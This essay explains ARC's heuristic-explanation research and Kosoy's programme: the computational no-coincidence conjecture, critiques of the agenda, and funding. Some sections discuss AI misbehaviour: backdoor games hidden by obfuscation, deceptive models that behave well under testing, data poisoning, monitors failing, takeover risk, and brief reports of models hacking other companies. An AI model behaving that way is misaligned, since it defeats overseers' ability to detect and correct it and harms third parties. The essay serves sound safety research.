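A network must have an explanation before ARC can compare how hard it is to explain with how hard it is to train. When Christiano set out ARC's plan in 2026, he judged separately whether explanations exist and how hard they are to find. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was.

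In a trained network, the phenomenon to explain is the network's good performance on its task, which gradient descent found. The bet about compute is therefore that anyone with enough compute to train a network also has enough to explain it. This could fail even if every network has an explanation, because a short explanation can take impossibly long to find.

### Coincidences and reasons

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians often believe statements that nobody has proved. For example, most mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If 3s made up 11% of the digits, there would presumably have to be a reason for the extra 3s, and there is no sign of one. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason.

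The reason need not be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for the bias but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproved.

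Christiano thinks that people have eventually understood essentially every such surprising computation well enough to predict its result from how it works. This record is encouraging, but it may not carry over to neural networks. Mathematicians choose what to study and may prefer phenomena they have some hope of understanding, whereas gradient descent doesn't select for behaviours that people can understand.

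### The conjecture about reversible circuits

ARC formulated a precise version of the principle in 2023, and Neyman later wrote it up. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length and give different inputs different outputs. A circuit C on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

The Alignment Research Center suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. In each layer, the 3n wires are randomly assigned to the gates, three to each gate, and every gate applies a randomly chosen one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

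If such a circuit's outputs were completely random, the chance that it has property P would be about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has about a one in a million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would therefore expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of getting none is around 10^(−455,000). There are fewer than 10^(70,000) circuits of this size, so we wouldn't expect even one to have property P by chance.

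Some circuits do have it, though. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, so no output can end in zeros if the input did. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structure like this, and that a short piece of advice can point it out. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time program V that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, and either accepts or rejects them, such that:

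1. For every C with property P, there is a π that makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V is allowed some mistakes, and it may be unable to avoid them. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. It has property P with probability about 1/e (37%), and there may be no further reason why one such circuit has P and another doesn't. V must accept every circuit that has P, so it may also have to accept similar circuits that don't. These mistakes don't contradict the conjecture because circuits that leave a third of their bits unchanged are extremely rare.

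If V could never accept a circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, every puzzle without a solution would then have a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false, as does ARC. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC explains that 99% is much easier than 100% because almost all random objects look random in every respect one might check. V can accept the few circuits that have a suspicious feature, such as an unusual mix of gates, without working out whether the feature gives them property P.

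An outsider's post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argues that under one extra assumption the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. Unless NP = coNP, even the stronger version must allow V to make some mistakes.

There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. ARC randomly generated small circuits with property P and found that the reason they had it was obvious on inspection, but this may not hold for larger circuits. ARC had earlier proved a similar principle for triangles in random networks of points and lines. If such a network has far more triangles than expected by chance, there is short advice that lets a program confirm that something is unusual without counting every triangle. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the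 principle properly, and moved on to circuits.

One commenter doubted the idea, citing Stephen Wolfram's view that many simple systems have no shortcut for predicting what they do. On this view, most mathematical truths are arbitrary and can be explained only by checking them. ARC replied by counting how many chances a coincidence had to occur. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 different computations. If something happens in 1% of computations, we should expect about ten cases among those 1,000, and none of them needs an explanation. ARC's principle applies only to events too improbable to expect even once in that many chances. This answers the general objection that some facts are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a sufficiently improbable fact always has an explanation.

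The Hadamard conjecture is a harder case. It is the claim that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and couldn't find one. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, points out that ARC is more or less committed to saying that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it. He calls this an awkward basis for an alignment agenda.

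### A version for wide neural networks

Random reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks that could replace the circuits. The calculation above requires a circuit to behave like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Many random networks don't. In a deep random ReLU network, for example, different inputs produce increasingly similar values as they pass through the layers.

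Dunbar and Aaronson showed, using an approximation for very wide networks, that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. For example, let k be the correlation between the sums that a neuron receives for two different inputs, with the weights scaled so that each sum has a variance of 1. If each neuron squares its sum and subtracts 1, its average output is zero and the correlation in the next layer is k². A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.25, then to 0.06, then to 0.004. Without the subtraction, the average output is 1 and the next correlation is (1 + 2k²)/3. Over many layers, any starting correlation between −1 and 1 then approaches 0.5, so the outputs never become independent.

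The common activation function tanh averages zero, and ReLU would too if one subtracted about 0.4 from its output. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n neurons per layer and a depth proportional to log n. The rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s produces an output whose n values are all negative.

As written, this version seems to need a fix. A random network gives an all-negative output for any one input with probability 2^(−n), so it has one such output on average over all 2ⁿ inputs. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no all-negative output. V has to accept every one of those networks when given the right advice, so it can't reject 99% of all networks. Requiring only half of the n values to be negative would make the property rare again.

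Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They think the truth of ARC's conjecture about circuits would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they would expect inscrutable circuits to be common and to occur inside AI models. Neither conclusion quite follows. Even if the conjecture is false, gradient descent might never produce the inscrutable networks, because it doesn't sample at random from all networks with a surprising property. If the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that good advice exists, and a developer still has to find it.

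### What an explainer should leave unexplained

Christiano's optimism about the computation needed to find explanations draws on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians working by hand found thousands of interesting phenomena and could reliably explain them. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it can also find their explanations if someone sets up the search properly.

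Matolcsi, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), doubts that anyone can explain every behaviour of a network with the compute available in training. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* introduces three posts in which he sets out his objections. When he wrote them in 2025, he gave the ambitious version of ARC's plan about a 0% chance of success, while he thought his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20%.

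He illustrates his main worry with a language model that usually predicts "Obama" after reading "Barack". A full explanation would have to cover the American election of 2008 and its causes, and the model's weights don't contain all that. For the model, this is just a pattern in the training text, so an explanation should state the pattern without explaining it further. But if an explainer may do this with any pattern it finds, it could also state that the model behaves well whenever testers ask it to, which would be true of a deceptive model too.

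In 2025, ARC didn't plan to draw a sharp line between the two. It planned to limit the explainer's compute to a fraction of that used for training, and to use a scoring rule that rewarded explaining important things first. Matolcsi thought such a rule might be impossible to write. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected these facts. An explanation that derives both from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately, but to find it, the explainer would have to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model hasn't learned. The explainer might use up its compute on discoveries like this before it reached anything dangerous.

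A defender of the plan replied that gradient descent already handles a similar problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general pattern. Training settles this by reducing error, and a good scoring rule might do the same for explanations. Matolcsi answered that the explainer's task is harder because it has to explain any scheming in the model, even scheming that doesn't affect performance, without wasting effort on all the other details that don't affect performance either.

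In 2026, Christiano responded by describing a different plan. ARC had once thought it might have to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns. He agrees that this was alarming, because ARC might have accepted "the model tells the truth" in the same way. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. If a chess program wins much less often after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to predict the size of the drop against a given opponent more accurately than one could by playing a number of games.

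Under this plan, the explainer builds one explanation of the whole model's structure, as in the matching sampling principle, so it doesn't have to choose which behaviours to explain. The estimator treats everything the explanation leaves out as random, and becomes more accurate with more computing time. To answer a very specific question, it may also need advice about as long as the question itself.

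This removes Matolcsi's budgeting problem. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer excuse a bad estimate of a pure computation by calling it a brute regularity. But ARC now has to explain all of a model's structure, including the parts unrelated to safety. Christiano accepts that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

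Matolcsi also asked how far an explanation may rely on goals. People expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, and they don't need to know the details. Similarly, one could explain why the vault's cameras show a diamond by saying that a competent AI wants them to, but that would be equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Christiano's revised plan seems to rule out this shortcut for the AI itself, since the explanation has to derive the AI's competence from its weights. The shortcut is still tempting for agents outside the network, such as a second AI that the first one builds. Christiano agrees that ARC's methods wouldn't guarantee that the second AI is aligned, but he hopes the first would use good alignment techniques, as a human researcher would.

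Even a correct explanation might not help with very rare behaviour. Every practical estimate has some error, and if the error is larger than the behaviour's probability, we can't use the estimate to tell a small risk from none. Hilton listed this among the objections that worried him most.

### Networks that hide their structure

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time could learn anything from the scrambled code except its outputs for given inputs. They call this indistinguishability obfuscation. A network scrambled this way would still have a short explanation, consisting of the original program and the steps used to scramble it, but nobody could work out that explanation from the finished weights. Obfuscation is therefore compatible with Christiano's bet that explanations exist, but it threatens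 his bet that people can find them with a realistic amount of computing time.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a related problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor, which makes a function misbehave on a particular input called the trigger:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from some class, and a distribution of inputs. Each function answers 0 or 1.
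2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could hide the backdoor. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose an f that answers 1 there and an f\* that answers 1 somewhere else. The defender would then see f\* answer 0 on the trigger, but an ordinary function would nearly always answer 0 on the input the defender was given too.

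If the defender has unlimited computing time, whether it can win depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win with near certainty if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender learns what the function should do from a sample of other inputs, predicts its answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and f\* differs from f on one input in a million. A sample of about 10,000 inputs has at most a 1% chance of including one where the two functions differ, so even a defender who has f\* is almost certainly learning from f's answers. A known learning method then predicts f's answer on the trigger with an error rate of at most 100/10,000,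 or 1%. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the resulting prediction disagrees with the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

Christiano and colleagues proved that when computing time is limited, the defender can still win on any class of functions that can be learned efficiently, and on some classes that can't. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can use obfuscation to hide the change.

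Since neural networks can imitate such circuits, a defence that works on every finished network seems infeasible. Ordinary training may not produce networks this hard to read, because the attacker in the proof scrambles the function on purpose, which gradient descent isn't designed to do. ARC doesn't want to rely on this difference, though, because its worst-case standard also covers models that have learned to hide what they do.

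The defender in the game also sees only the finished function, a restriction that ARC hopes to escape. In his overview of ARC's research, Winer proposes recording each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. Whenever the model learned a fact, the estimator would receive the same fact as advice. If the model later used unfamiliar chemistry in a dangerous plan, the estimator would already have that chemistry as advice.

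The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed give a complete and very short description of the weights of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. But an estimator would have to repeat the whole training run to get anything from this description. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls these thoughts half-baked, and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

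Watching training also raises practical problems. A developer may have trained its base model years ago and only refined it since, in which case Matolcsi thinks ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. The explainer would also have to start during pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text in general, and produce something that still explains the model after the developer has trained it for a specific job. ARC argues, though nobody has tested it, that if general prediction prepares a model for many jobs, a general explanation could be just as adaptable.

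### Facts about the outside world

Hilton first answered Matolcsi by setting a smaller goal. If ARC could build a formal framework for heuristic arguments and convincingly apply it to neural networks, he expected it to be useful for something, even if ARC's particular plans for it failed. Matolcsi replied that even this goal requires a way to handle brute regularities in data. After talking to others, Hilton largely agreed, because any model realistic enough to raise alignment problems will have learned from real data. He still thought it easier to develop explanations first and deal with the data afterwards, but accepted that ARC should do some of both in parallel.

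A second network, trained to generate realistic inputs from random numbers, could replace the real data. How often the model causes a catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical question. But developers would have to train the generator on real data, so its weights would contain the same brute facts, and ARC would have to explain those instead.

ARC instead favours the approach described above, in which an estimator learns facts about the world from samples and analyses only the model mechanistically. Christiano counts facts about tools among these, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct answers, and wants them all to be as simple as possible. For example, a language model needs only a tiny part of its capacity to store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so an estimator that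 selects for simple facts wouldn't include it among its facts about the world.

Winer's simplest example shows what ARC could gain. Suppose the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and a model fails whenever its input is above 4. The true failure rate is about 3 in 100,000, so running the model on 100 sampled inputs will almost certainly produce no failures. But the same 100 inputs give the mean to within about 0.1, and an estimator that has found the failure threshold can use that mean to calculate a failure rate of between 2 and 5 in 100,000.

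The method works here because we knew that the distribution was normal. Suppose that one input in 1,000 comes from a second source, centred on 4. The true failure rate is then about 50 in 100,000, more than ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 samples came from the second source. Winer acknowledges that his proposal needs some prior assumption about the inputs. Nobody knows which assumption would be safe for inputs like the questions people ask a chatbot, and rare dangers depend on the unusual inputs that a simple assumption leaves out.

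His reason for trusting samples is that nothing has optimised the world to fool developers. In a footnote, ARC's overview makes an exception for data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples in the data. That exception could become large if AI systems write much of the text that later models learn from, because an estimator that relied on such data would be relying on the output of systems that might be misaligned.

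### Is independence the right place to start?

Vaintrob, who had worked on the triangle problem, wrote a long critique in the comments on ARC's 2024 research overview. He thought heuristic arguments were a productive subject, but saw no strong reason to base a whole alignment plan on them. He compared this with Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata such as the Game of Life, which can be well worth studying even if they aren't the basis of physics.

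Vaintrob noted that surprise accounting can score an explanation that someone already has, but doesn't show how to find one. He also wanted ARC to test its assumptions on real networks. For example, ARC had no proposal for what an explainer should treat as independent in a network that draws a cat's fur, whose texture is only partly random. Vaintrob thought that a healthy field would have at least some guesses about questions like this.

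Hilton called it probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said he couldn't fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, but was less committed to any particular form of that notion. He thought ARC had focused too much on its most specific ideas. He also argued that ordinary interpretability research, which looks for explanations that people can understand, had so far done little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob thought performance on practical tasks was the wrong test, since Darwin's theory counted as progress long before anyone used it to breed better crops.

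ARC reasons about the worst case, so it avoids assumptions about how networks work, since training might produce a network that violates them. Vaintrob's most useful point in reply is that some assumptions are robust. Physicists have built successful theories on properties that only a large, noticeable change to a system can destroy. If trained networks have properties like this, an explainer could rely on them and would have much less to search through. This might make explanations practical to find even if ARC's more general bet about how hard they are to find is wrong.

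ARC has since moved some way in his direction by testing its estimators against sampling on particular kinds of network. But its successes so far are with random weights, where independence is a natural assumption. They can't show whether independence is also a good starting point for a network that has learned to draw fur.

### What would confirm or sink each bet

Proving that explanations always exist would be very hard. The Alignment Research Center suspects that its conjecture about circuits, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. The best realistic confirmation would be a specific program V that people tried hard to fool and couldn't.

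A disproof would also have to take an unusual form. A reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that nobody can refute the conjecture by presenting a family of circuits and proving that they all have property P for no reason. The proof would be finite, so it could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. ARC replied that someone might still show that every possible V misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit. ARC says a disproof might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction, unless the disproof only exploited a flaw in the conjecture's wording.

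The bet about compute is easier to test. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several different networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases. He would also be impressed by a method that worked only for AlgZoo's networks that find the second-largest number, but he would want to look at the details before changing his mind. To support Christiano's bet, the method would also have to run automatically and pass the scaling test described above.

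The most damaging result for ARC would be a failure under favourable conditions. Suppose researchers train small networks on tasks with no real-world data, keep a complete record of training, and give the explainer several times the compute used in training. If its estimates were still worse than sampling, and the gap widened as the networks grew, neither brute regularities nor obfuscation could have caused the failure. ARC might still be right that an explanation exists, but it would have little reason to expect that a developer would have enough compute to find it.

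## Is there time for either programme, and who uses its results?

Even if every network has an explanation that developers have the resources to use, ARC still has to learn how to find it before AI systems become too capable for today's safety methods. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 although he thought it would probably not do this in time. Kosoy's theory is further from applying to trained networks and has fewer people working on it, so time is an even bigger problem for her programme.

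### Christiano's case for a long shot

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, existing methods for alignment and control break down, meaning that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

He worries that several kinds of safety research could fail together. Many researchers adjust the details of training, hoping that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. If every sufficiently capable model learns to do whatever training rewards, none of these adjustments will help. Others build monitoring systems, which stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better tests might reveal that a model is misaligned, but developers would still need a way to fix it.

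They could slow down at that point, but Christiano expects this to delay things by months or years. He thinks the chance that anyone could delay uncontrollable AI by four years is below 50%. He also expects those years to be chaotic, with people too busy with immediate threats to invent a new approach to alignment, so he wants some researchers to start on one now.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals require a method that finds explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, works on models trained on real-world data, and lets researchers answer questions they couldn't answer by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This is much less than 10% because success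 wouldn't remove all the risk, and someone might succeed later without ARC's present work. If, for instance, success halved the risk and working now raised the chance of success by four percentage points, the risk would fall by 2%.

He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6–12 months, or by about mid-2027. Finding out early would waste less of its researchers' time, but success would take longer to confirm. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer writes that ARC has neglected the question of what to align a model to, and won't be able to test techniques for this "for years". One difficulty is getting an AI to improve the world, as its user would eventually judge it, without influencing the user to judge it more favourably.

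### Would existing methods be a better use of effort?

Christiano says one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC is that people could instead make stronger use of existing methods, which developers aren't pushing to their limits. He thinks it fairly likely that these methods could work all the way to superhuman AI, but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly.

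A reader asked how this fits with Christiano's overall estimate of the risk of takeover, which is also around 20–30%. He replied that if existing methods broke down, people might still avoid a takeover by finding new ones or agreeing not to build AI they can't control. Suppose existing methods break down in 25% of cases and half of those end in takeover, while bad implementation causes a takeover in a sixth of the other 75%. Each route then adds 12.5 percentage points, for a total risk of 25%. On these invented figures, half the risk would come from cases where existing methods would have been enough.

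Another commenter thought Christiano was too generous to existing methods. The commenter argued that most alignment work in practice is reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and doesn't even align current models. The latest hacking incidents seemed to occur at similar rates in all developers' models, although the developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano counts this kind of training as an existing method and gives it a better chance of helping than the commenter does.

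If the commenter is right, the case for a backup like ARC's is stronger. But the commenter also complained that developers had taken weeks to notice that their models were hacking other companies. Closer supervision, which needs no new mathematics, might reduce that risk considerably.

Other readers doubted that ARC's success would solve alignment. One pointed out that following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on what the person meant, and that a model's weights don't determine which it is. When someone asked a related question, Christiano answered that ARC is working first on purely computational quantities, whose meaning is exact, and will later extend the work to things people can observe. He has ideas about how to refer to hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault, but calls them "far from a complete story".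 So even if finding explanations proved feasible, ARC would have more work to do in the same limited time.

Success might also shorten the time available. Another reader noted that a compact explanation of how an AI does something could help developers build an AI that does it more efficiently. MIRI kept most of its later research private partly because of a similar worry.

### MIRI's and Kosoy's answers

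MIRI responded to the shortage of time by putting policy first. Its view that alignment research is very unlikely to progress fast enough is close to Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC. They differ more about what happens if the new theory comes too late. Christiano thinks existing methods will probably be enough if developers use them well enough, whereas MIRI's leaders expected the field's slow progress to lead to human extinction.

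The two strategies are compatible, because a delay is more useful if researchers have promising work to do during it. Christiano himself works one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Kosoy's funding proposal for her research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), has no comparable probability or deadline. She asks for money to employ one more researcher for about a year, and says the theory will "ultimately" apply to alignment methods. She lists three ways the project could fail: CORAL might not find a suitable researcher, the person it hires might not be skilled enough, or the chosen research direction might not work. She doesn't list the possibility that dangerous AI arrives before the theory is ready.

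That omission may only reflect the small scale of the request. But it is hard to see how two or three people could get from the present theory to the superintelligent AI she hopes to build in a few years, and Soares guessed that research of this kind would take a century. Her programme seems to need a global moratorium, which she would support, more than ARC's does.

### Staff, money and recruits

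Few people work on either programme. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 people work full time on heuristic explanations and 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda, compared with 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering neural networks. Christiano thinks the most ambitious reverse-engineering work is the closest alternative to ARC's approach, but that ARC's is significantly more likely to succeed.

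ARC is trying to grow. When Christiano returned, it was advertising for a chief of staff and a lead for automating its research, and it planned another hiring round for researchers within a few months. It also takes on fellows through MATS, a ten-week training programme for AI safety researchers, which runs this year from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows work in ARC's Berkeley offices and each meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Outsiders can also work on ARC's research problems through its White-Box Estimation Challenge.

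When Kosoy wrote CORAL's funding proposal, she and Appel were its only staff. They had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, and from a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI. By March 2026, the request for money to hire a third researcher had raised nothing. ARIA lists its "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" grant to Kosoy as closed.

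There are also fewer ways to join her programme now. In 2022, Kosoy advertised for a mathematician and offered a prize with a fast track into research. She ran a MATS track in 2023 and asked who would be interested in a mentorship programme in February 2025. She has marked all these calls as closed, and MATS lists no current track with her. She has an academic base, though, as a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, where her research is the same as her work for CORAL.

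Some larger funders do support mathematical work on alignment. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a £27 million fund from governments, companies and charities. AISI and its partners chose 60 projects, in fields including mathematics and learning theory, from more than 800 applications. Grants were as large as £1 million, well above CORAL's annual spending. AISI had said it would open applications for another round in the summer, but according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

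### Who uses the results

Neither programme has produced much that an AI developer could use yet, because ARC's methods work mainly on random networks and Kosoy's guarantees don't cover deep learning. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists five outputs on heuristic explanations and six on Kosoy's agenda. None of them describes a developer applying the theory to a deployed model.

The known users of these results are mostly researchers developing or testing the theories. For example, Dunbar and Aaronson adapted ARC's conjecture about circuits to neural networks, and Aryal and colleagues wrote the first infra-Bayesian agent. Learning theorists have also accepted Kosoy's papers at their conferences, but this doesn't show that they use her results to solve their own problems.

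ARC has a plausible way to attract more outside users. Winer suggests giving academics estimation problems about systems they already understand. One academic could extend ARC's algorithm to transformers, another could study Turing machines, and a third could work on a problem from condensed matter physics. A physicist with no interest in alignment might then use an estimator because it was faster than sampling. The problem of real-world data isn't ready to give to academics because it still takes too much background to explain.

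### Can AI systems speed up the mathematics?

Both programmes might need less time if AI systems could do much of the research. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano wants the automation lead to build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and automate as much of ARC's work as possible. The search for new estimators seems well suited to automation because it is, in Winer's words, "extremely parallelizable", and because researchers can score each candidate by comparing its accuracy with that of sampling for the same compute.

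In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra contributed to Kosoy's programme by deriving a tighter regret bound for linear robust bandits from her and Pathak's notes. This was a real contribution, because no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly. But Kosoy and Pathak had already defined the problem, chosen what to measure and proved a weaker bound, and researchers already knew the best possible rate. This shows that AI can speed up work on a well-posed problem, with a good deal of supervision.

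Much of the remaining work isn't well posed, so it can't be given to AI as conjectures to prove. MATS tells applicants for its theory projects that finding the right formalization is part of the work. ARC still hasn't precisely stated what "mechanistic" means or how anomaly detection should work. Winer also says that ARC has no good general way to encode a network's structure as advice, and that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find simple examples it fully understands.

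AI might propose the definitions too, but training a model to do this well is harder because there is no quick test of whether a definition captures the right idea. Christiano worries that conceptual research by AI could remain "slop", optimised for how it performs in the short term. Even if the AI's ideas were good, people might need a long time to understand them well enough to rely on them.

A comment under his post illustrates the difficulty. The commenter included a summary, written by the AI model Fable, of a private tool that supposedly calculates the accuracy of AlgZoo networks exactly from their weights. According to the summary, the accuracy of the 432-weight network that ARC has challenged people to explain is 0.953019, identical to the result of random sampling.

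The tool's figure matches the sampled accuracy to six decimal places, which is a reason for suspicion. Even with a million random inputs, sampling would typically miss the true accuracy by about 0.0002, so a separate calculation from the weights would be unlikely to match it so closely. The tool may have analysed the same inputs that it used for sampling, in which case its figure isn't an independent mechanistic estimate. An AI can produce such a claim in minutes, but a person who knows what ARC means by an explanation still has to check it.

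However, faster technical work can also help researchers find better definitions. Winer says that concrete estimation problems have clarified ARC's larger aims, which then led to more technical progress. He adds that ARC still learns something important from each new kind of network. AI could also look for counterexamples to proposed definitions. One reader refuted a conjecture of Kosoy's with a simple example about a Go program, and an AI could try thousands of such examples before researchers built anything on a conjecture. Counterexamples are often easy to check once found, so looking for them is probably a safer use of AI in conceptual work than asking it for definitions.
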